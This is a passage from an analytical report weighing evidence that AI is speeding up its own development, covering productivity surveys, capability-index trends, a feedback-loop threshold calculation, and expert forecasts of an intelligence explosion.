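There are other reasons to think the survey's figures are too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and those who find AI useful may have been more likely to respond. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. METR could examine the public work of two of them, and was confident that both had exaggerated.

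Anthropic's staff reported a larger productivity gain, roughly fourfold, when the company polled 130 of them on Slack for the document that accompanied Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. METR suspects that people answering Anthropic's surveys think about how long their current tasks would take without AI, including tasks they would otherwise have skipped. If so, the fourfold figure is more comparable to the threefold gain in speed in METR's survey than to the 1.4 to 2 times gain in value.

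Part of the difference could still be real. METR found that people who used AI more and had more experience with it reported higher gains, and Anthropic's staff are likely to be heavy, experienced users. Cunningham and colleagues nevertheless call the fourfold figure very likely an overestimate, and nobody has checked it against an experiment inside the company.

### What companies say about their overall pace

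Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report published in October, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI was automating some parts of the work. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), Google's internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer them or contribute.

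The 88% is less informative than it sounds. Huxiu's *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026) reports that AI completed 91.3% of Google DeepMind's code changes as of September, but only 11.9% of requests to merge code counted as fully autonomous, which required fewer than three rounds of human instruction. The other 88.1% could include both a change that took three short messages and one whose core a person rewrote. The steady internal index is better evidence about pace because it measures how good the models are, regardless of how Google's engineers produced them.

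On 29 November Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, seemed to contradict the October finding. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reports that he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. The article uses the term broadly, to include AI that assists human scientists.

Both statements could be true. AI might contribute a lot to each new model while the models improve no faster than before, or its contribution might have grown during the autumn. Each statement also serves its source's interests. An executive promoting new models has a reason to make the lab's methods sound powerful, while a company writing a safety report has a reason not to announce that its AI is accelerating its own development. The October finding deserves more weight because it rests on a measured trend,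 while "a major factor" is vague.

Google's recent gains also have a more ordinary explanation. In August, Fortune (2026) reported on stalled models and missed deadlines at Google DeepMind. An unnamed engineer said Google usually responded to serious underperformance with a huge reorganisation that shifted computing power and priorities. A lab that has just fixed such problems could improve unusually quickly for a while, whether or not AI was doing more of the research.

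OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in September, measures how well its agents do at research tasks, but those figures can't be converted into months saved on the next model. In its July announcement of GPT-5.6, quoted by Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI also said that the share of research compute used to run coding models inside the company had grown 100-fold in six months. A share can't exceed 100%, so it must have started at 1% or less. Chips are scarce, and OpenAI would hardly have moved so many of them to coding agents unless its managers thought the agents were worth it. That is better evidence than a line count, but it still measures the compute used rather than the resulting progress, and the managers could be wrong about the benefit.

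### The trend in AI capabilities

If AI is speeding up its own development, models should eventually improve faster. One way to check is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one score. In September 2026, Epoch AI reported that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

Scores then rose above that trend. *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174, five points above the previous record, held by GPT-6 Astra. A week later, Epoch AI found that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with Fable 5.2. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had also scored above the trend. Fable 5.2's five-point lead over GPT-6 Astra equals about four months of progress at the old rate, but ARC Prize had published its results for GPT-6 Astra only in September.

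More compute could explain a jump of this size. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a 2.7-fold increase in training compute adds about 6.5 points to a model's score. On that estimate, a company could gain five points by using slightly more than twice the training compute. Google attributed Argon's high score to extra compute and investment in its organisation, according to Decrypt.

The older trend can also be explained without self-improvement. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the compute used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year, which would add 9 to 10.5 points annually. Algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year, which would add another 7. Together these add up to 16 to 18 points a year, more than the 14 that Epoch AI measured. The figures for compute since 2024 are uncertain, so the difference may mean little, but the estimates leave no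 extra growth to attribute to self-improvement. AI may still have contributed to some of the efficiency gains.

Release dates also affect the record. Companies publish a few models a year, so the record moves in jumps, and holding a model back for testing makes the jump later and larger. A single discovery could also lift several models above the trend without changing how fast later models improve.

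On the other hand, a real speed-up could be too small to see yet. Suppose AI has quadrupled the output of a lab's researchers, and labour counts for a third of research effort, the weight Ho and Whitfill used for OpenAI. Total effort then rises by about 60%. If efficiency improves in proportion, its contribution to the index goes from 7 points a year to about 11. One extra point every three months would be easy to miss when new records come in jumps of five. The late-2026 scores therefore fit either no acceleration or a modest one. A year of scores above the old trend would be much harder to explain by release dates or a single reorganisation.

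### Is the loop strong enough to sustain itself?

A modest boost from AI is different from a self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress keeps speeding up with no extra staff or chips. Cunningham and colleagues tried to calculate how much AI would have to help for that to happen. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

return to research × gain in research effort per index point × index points per unit of efficiency > 1

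They set the return to research at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research resources have both been tripling each year, so each doubling of efficiency takes twice as much research as the one before. They assume that one unit of efficiency, a 2.7-fold improvement, adds the same 6.5 points as a 2.7-fold increase in training compute. The condition becomes 1 × gain × 6.5 > 1, so the gain must be more than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15% per point.

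Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. If each point raises research effort by 15%, effort nearly doubles, which is roughly what the next doubling of efficiency requires. If each point raises effort by more than that, each doubling comes sooner than the last.

In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, Anthropic would meet the threshold if its researchers became 15% more productive when they switched from Claude Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8.

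To estimate the actual gain, they compared Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 alongside Claude Code. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. They assumed that AI gave engineers no measurable help at the start of this period and accepted the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported near the end. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9% per point, because the sixteenth root of 4 is 1.09. A gain of 15% per point would have made researchers more than nine times as productive.

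At 9%, the feedback loop weakens on its own. Each doubling of efficiency raises research effort by a little under half, but the next doubling needs twice as much effort, so it takes about a third longer than the last.

### How firm are the 15% and the 9%?

The 6.5 is the best-measured of the three inputs, but Gundlach and colleagues found that some algorithms help mainly in large training runs, which casts doubt on the assumption that efficiency and compute raise the index equally. The tripling of research resources is closer to a guess. Cunningham and colleagues found estimates for the growth of staff and chips, but no data on what companies spend on running AI systems for research, and they don't know how research budgets are divided among staff, chips and running AI systems. If OpenAI's growing use of coding agents already takes up much of its budget, research resources have grown faster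 than they assumed and the threshold is above 15%.

The growth of algorithmic efficiency matters even more. Cunningham and colleagues chose a threefold yearly gain from a 2024 study of pretraining, the main stage of training a language model. The table shows what the threshold would be with each of the other estimates they list, if everything else stayed the same.

| Yearly growth in efficiency | What the estimate covers | Threshold per index point |
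|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | Pretraining of the largest models | 18% |
| 3 times | Pretraining | 15% |
| 3.5 times | All stages of training | 13% |
| 10 times | All stages of training, in a 2026 estimate by Anson Ho | 7% |

With the last estimate, however, the 9% gain is enough for the loop to sustain itself, so the calculation can't rule out that it was already doing so.

But the 9% is probably too high. If the true gain over those 16 points was twofold, the top of METR's range for value, the gain per point is 4%. Engineers' time is also only one part of research effort. With labour weighted at one-third, even if people really did produce four times as much, total effort would rise by only 3% per point, well below every threshold in the table. The fourfold figure and the 16 points don't quite match either, because the fourfold figure comes from a poll about Claude use published with Mythos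 Preview and the 16 points come from Opus 4.8's score.

The 9% is also an average, and Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising. They note that moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If the first eight of the 16 points brought no benefit and the last eight brought the whole fourfold gain, the recent gain would be 19% a point, above the threshold, while the average would still be 9%.

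METR's survey shows little sign of such a sharp rise. Respondents answered one of the value questions for different dates, and the median was 1.3 times for March 2025, 2 times for March 2026 and 2.5 times for March 2027. If the index rises 14 points a year, the median grows about 3% per point in the first year and under 2% in the second. But respondents recalled the 2025 figure from memory and forecast the 2027 one, so this is weak evidence against a rising return.

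A self-sustaining acceleration had probably not begun by the time of these calculations. The main reason to think so is that the highest estimate of AI's help is also the least reliable. Chan and colleagues agree that productivity gains had not reached the threshold, but think newer systems are likely approaching it.

### The data that companies could provide

Much of this uncertainty exists because the companies don't publish the relevant figures. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to disclose how fast their algorithmic efficiency is growing, what share of technical advances AI produces, and how they divide research spending between people, data, experiments and running AI systems. They also ask for staff numbers that separate researchers from engineers, and for the amount of compute used to train models since 2024, because outside estimates have become unreliable.

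Some of these requests would take little work. For example, managers could estimate how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice both. If they answered 10%, 20% and 100%, extra researchers and extra compute would each be of little use without the other, and a large number of automated researchers would soon run short of compute for experiments. If doubling the researchers alone gave 80%, a shortage of compute would be much less of an obstacle. METR likewise recommends asking managers how much value AI adds, because they may judge it more objectively than the people using it.

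Cunningham and colleagues' most useful proposal is a randomised trial of how much extra capability helps. A company could give some teams its newest model and others the previous one, then compare what they achieve. This would measure the gain per index point directly, instead of comparing people's memories of 2025 with their impressions of 2026. It would also avoid much of the problem that spoiled METR's second trial, because nobody would have to work without AI.

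Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report standard measures to officials and outside auditors. Existing rules either don't properly cover AI that companies use for their own research or don't specify what to report, and the figures companies release voluntarily are incomplete. Because companies use new systems internally before selling them, an acceleration could go on for months before it appeared in any public index.

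## Who takes the idea seriously now, and how have the forecasts fared?

Companies keep most of the relevant figures private, so anyone estimating the probability of an intelligence explosion has to rely partly on expert judgement. In 2009 a panel of leading AI researchers wanted to reassure the public about the idea, but in 2026 some of the best-known people in the field asked governments to prepare for an intelligence explosion.

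### The 2009 panel and the 2026 paper

In 2008 the president of AAAI, a professional association of AI researchers, convened a panel on the long-term effects of AI. After months of discussion and a meeting at Asilomar, California, the panel's chairs, Horvitz and Selman (2009), reported "overall skepticism about the prospect of an intelligence explosion" in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*. One subgroup suggested telling people outside the field that such radical outcomes were unlikely.

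Their interim report gives no probability and hardly any argument for this view, though it mentions that AI researchers found the field's progress somewhat disappointing. Some panellists wanted researchers to define "intelligence explosion" better and work out how likely its different versions were. That was good advice, and most of the models researchers now argue about came later.

Seventeen years later, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft co-wrote the paper by Chan and colleagues, which has 22 authors. The others include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, pioneers of deep learning; Andrew Barto, a founder of reinforcement learning; Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They write that AI is on track to automate most AI research and development within a few years, and possibly all of it. They think preliminary evidence suggests that this could set off an intelligence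 explosion, and they want the highest levels of government to make preparing for it an urgent priority.

They don't say how likely an explosion is. They call the evidence on compute mixed, and admit that they have no direct evidence on how much slow steps such as training runs would limit progress, nor data on which research tasks will stay hard to automate. They give few dates. One comes from extending METR's trend in the length of tasks AI can complete, which suggests that AI could complete months-long research projects by mid-2028.

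Someone could agree with both documents, because an unlikely event is still possible, and their advice differs more than their claims do. Horvitz was reporting a panel's opinion in 2009, so the two texts don't prove that he changed his mind. The newer paper's author list doesn't measure expert opinion either, because people sign papers they agree with. Some of these authors work for companies that profit from belief in powerful AI, and two of them, Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth, wrote part of the research that the paper relies on. Still, the 2009 panel could treat the intelligence explosion as a subject for futurists and science-fiction writers, and the people who take it seriously now no longer fit that description.

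### What researchers say when someone asks them

Surveys also reach researchers who wouldn't sign such a paper. Katja Grace and colleagues have repeatedly surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences, and 2,778 replied in late 2023. Their combined answers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than in the previous year's survey. Other respondents estimated when machines could fully automate every occupation, and their combined answer was 2116. Since occupations consist of tasks, the two dates should be close. The change in wording moved the forecast by 69 years, so neither date deserves much trust.

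Respondents to the same surveys judged an argument that once AI did nearly all research and development, the feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. In each round since 2016, about half of them or more gave the argument at least an even chance of being broadly correct. However, they were judging what would follow from automation, which many expected to be decades away.

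Researchers sounded more sceptical in a later poll. According to the think tank Brookings, an AAAI report of March 2025 found that 76% of 475 researchers thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general intelligence. But this doesn't rule out an intelligence explosion, because a system could be excellent at AI research without being generally intelligent, and automated researchers might find whatever current approaches lack.

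Interviews give a better idea of people's reasons. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports on interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had previously worked at one, and nine were academics. The rest came from other companies and nonprofits.

Twenty of the 25 people interviewed called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively. But 16 of the interviews included technical reasons to doubt explosive growth. Fifteen people distinguished carrying out research from having good ideas, which they often expected to be harder to automate.

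The company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while more of the academics saw major obstacles. All the company researchers had thought about the subject and discussed it regularly at work. One academic said that raising it at a university could get you "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". A former company researcher attributed the difference to having watched progress from the inside and seen earlier objections turn out to be false.

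Self-selection and professional interests could bias both groups, so the split can't tell us which one is right.

The sample doesn't show what most researchers think either. Only 25 of the 182 people whom Field and colleagues invited agreed to take part. They found seven by searching for papers on topics such as "intelligence explosion", and ten through personal recommendations and contacts from a training programme in AI safety. People who think the subject is silly would seldom turn up in such a search or accept the invitation.

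### Forecasts with dates

In August 2025, METR (2025) published a pilot survey, run with the Forecasting Research Institute, of eight people experienced in forecasting AI and ten "superforecasters", who have excellent records on general questions. The following May, in *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026) estimated when an AI system would be able to build its own successor without human involvement.

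Two interviews in November 2026 produced more numerical forecasts. In *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) interviews an alignment researcher who had recently joined OpenAI's board. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) interviews Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind and Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Event | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
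| METR's eight experts | August 2025 | AI progress triples in pace for two years before 2029 | 20% (median) |
| METR's ten superforecasters | August 2025 | The same | 8% (median) |
| Clark | May 2026 | AI can build its own successor by the end of 2027 | 30% |
| Clark | May 2026 | The same, by the end of 2028 | about 60% |
| Christiano | November 2026 | Superintelligence within a year, if companies don't slow down | about 33% |
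| Erdil | November 2026 | Software-driven explosion within three years | 10–20% |
| Kokotajlo | November 2026 | The same | over 50% |

The forecasts cover such different events that someone who gives 60% to one doesn't necessarily disagree with someone who gives 20% to another. Clark's forecast, for example, is about automation, not acceleration.

METR's question was more demanding than "triples" suggests, because it counted growth in training compute as well as better algorithms. Suppose compute grows fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, for a combined 12-fold gain. Tripling the pace means fitting three such years into one, a gain of 12 × 12 × 12, or 1,728-fold. If compute still grew only fourfold, efficiency would have to improve 432-fold in a year, which is about five and a half times the previous pace of software progress. An explosion in Chan and colleagues' sense would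 need more than that, but 20% is still a high probability for such a large departure from the existing trend.

METR also asked the forecasters what they would predict if AI beat human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month. The experts' median barely changed, at 20.5%, while the superforecasters' rose to 18%. Much of the two groups' disagreement about acceleration was therefore about whether AI would get that good at research by 2027.

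The experts and superforecasters disagreed far more about the consequences. The experts gave median probabilities above 18% to extreme events such as world energy use doubling or halving in a single year. The superforecasters gave every such event less than 0.5%, and the gap remained when both groups assumed that AI progress had accelerated. There were only 18 participants, and some of their estimates differed by several orders of magnitude, so replacing one or two people could have changed these medians a good deal.

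Clark's reason for not expecting full automation in 2027 was that AI research needed some unorthodox ideas, and that AI had not yet produced any of great importance. Five months later, an internal Claude model found the core of the 3-SAT algorithm by itself. That weakens his reason, although the algorithm solves a logic problem and is not a new way to train AI.

Erdil's doubts carry particular weight because four of the five central estimates of r in his own study of software were above 1, but he still doesn't think the evidence justifies high confidence that AI with a fixed stock of chips and data could improve by many orders of magnitude before the feedback loop died out. Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that companies will fully automate AI research in 2027, and that weaknesses such as AI's need for so much data would then disappear fairly quickly.

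### AI as a normal technology

The best-known alternative to forecasts like Kokotajlo's is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They use "normal" to include technologies as important as electricity and the internet. They reject the picture of AI as a separate species that acts for itself.

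Their main argument is that a technology changes the economy only as people build products with it, adopt those products and reorganise their work. When electricity arrived, factory owners first replaced the steam engine with an electric generator and gained little. They took about 40 years to learn to rearrange the factory around the assembly line. Better models don't remove delays like that. A bad model wouldn't prove the theory right either, and in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) warned people disappointed by GPT-5 that their disappointment was no reason to adopt it.

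Narayanan's position on recursive self-improvement has become more cautious. In 2025 remarks published by O'Reilly, he said its arrival would follow the usual slow pattern. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026), the text of a keynote he gave that July, he says his framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement.

Narayanan still doubts that AI building its own successor would lead automatically to superintelligence. A company might announce that its AI had done this when the system had merely tried thousands of small adjustments and kept the ones that worked. At the other extreme, AI might replace the creativity of hundreds of thousands of researchers around the world. He expects the trial-and-error kind to come sooner, because AI is much better at tasks whose answers can be checked. He also points out that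 testing a new medical treatment often takes 10 to 15 years, however clever the scientists are.

This is a strong argument against sudden change in hospitals and factories, but it is weaker inside an AI company. The company builds the model, uses it and can reorganise its work around it without waiting for customers or regulators. AI progress could therefore speed up greatly while the rest of the economy changed as gradually as Narayanan expects.

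His evidence on reliability applies to the companies too. His team tested models released over about two years and found that accuracy had risen sharply while reliability had risen by only 5 or 10 percentage points. An agent that solves 70% of problems could solve the same 70% every time, or it could fail unpredictably on any of them. A lab could safely let the first kind of agent do suitable parts of its research unsupervised, but it would have to keep checking the second kind.

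He was less convincing on creativity. In July he said that language models seemed nowhere close to the great moments of scientific insight. By the end of November, AI had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis and Claude had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Both results can be checked, which fits his view that AI does best at tasks with checkable answers, but they are hard to square with the idea that such tasks leave little room for insight.

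### Fast but gradual

Christiano expects a gradual rise and is alarmed by it. In a 2018 essay he argued that before anyone builds an AI system with an enormous effect on the world, someone will probably build a slightly worse one that already has a large effect. He reasoned that many companies are competing to build useful systems, so they are unlikely to leave a big gap between systems that are not much use and systems that transform everything.

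One objection is that humans went to the Moon and chimpanzees did not, although their brains are fairly similar. Christiano replied that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for science or engineering, so a small change could greatly improve those abilities. AI companies work directly on the abilities they can sell, which leaves less room for a single step to bring such a large improvement.

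He also proposed calling the rise gradual if world output doubled over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Even a gradual rise would require output to grow by about 19% a year for four years, compared with the usual 3% or so.

AI's abilities have so far developed roughly as Christiano expected. Coding assistants became useful well before anyone had an automated researcher, and scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose fairly steadily for two years. The economy has not developed as he expected, since world output is growing far more slowly than 19% a year. If superintelligence arrived by late 2027 and soon doubled the economy in a year, the rise would be abrupt by his own test. If slow adoption prevented that doubling, his prediction could still hold, but the economic warning he expected would come too late to help anyone prepare for superintelligence.

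### Comparing the forecasts with what happened

Sceptics have repeatedly underestimated what machines would soon be able to do, as Floridi did with the Turing test. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave it 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025.

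Christiano had also put the chance at 8%, in an exchange with Yudkowsky, who expected more sudden progress and put it at 16% or higher. The result favours Yudkowsky's view, but only by about two to one, and one contest isn't enough to show how smoothly AI improves.

People who expected rapid change have more often been wrong about its effect on jobs. In 2016, Hinton predicted that AI would outperform radiologists within five years and said hospitals should stop training them. AI as Normal Technology points out that the number of radiologists has since grown. One reason is that when a task becomes faster and cheaper, people often want more of it. Anyone who infers from AI's skill at coding and proofs that it will soon run a research lab could be repeating Hinton's mistake.

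The 2009 panel, for its part, has not been proved wrong. It expected no explosion, and there hasn't been one.

Accuracy about next year's benchmarks doesn't help much in choosing between the camps. Epoch AI compared survey forecasts of AI progress in 2025 with the results and found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later. The two groups can agree about the next model's scores and still disagree completely about what happens once AI does the research. The usual divisions are also shifting. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, superforecasters expected faster progress than experts did. Their median date for AI to complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time was 2028, compared with 2030 for the experts and 2037 for the public.

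Expert opinion is a good reason to take the possibility of an intelligence explosion seriously. Even Erdil, the doubter in his debate with Kokotajlo, gives it a 10–20% chance within three years, and Chalmers thought that a 1% chance within a century would justify having a hundred people work on the problem. But expert opinion doesn't help much in deciding whether the probability is 10% or 50%, because nobody has a track record of forecasting intelligence explosions. Many of these forecasters also rely on the same few data sets, so their agreement is weaker evidence than independent agreement would be.

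Some of the forecasts will soon be testable. If November 2027 passes without superintelligence, that will be only mild evidence against Christiano's forecast, because he considers that outcome more likely. Clark took a bigger risk by writing that if AI can't build its own successor by the end of 2028, the current approach probably has some fundamental deficiency that people will have to invent a way past.
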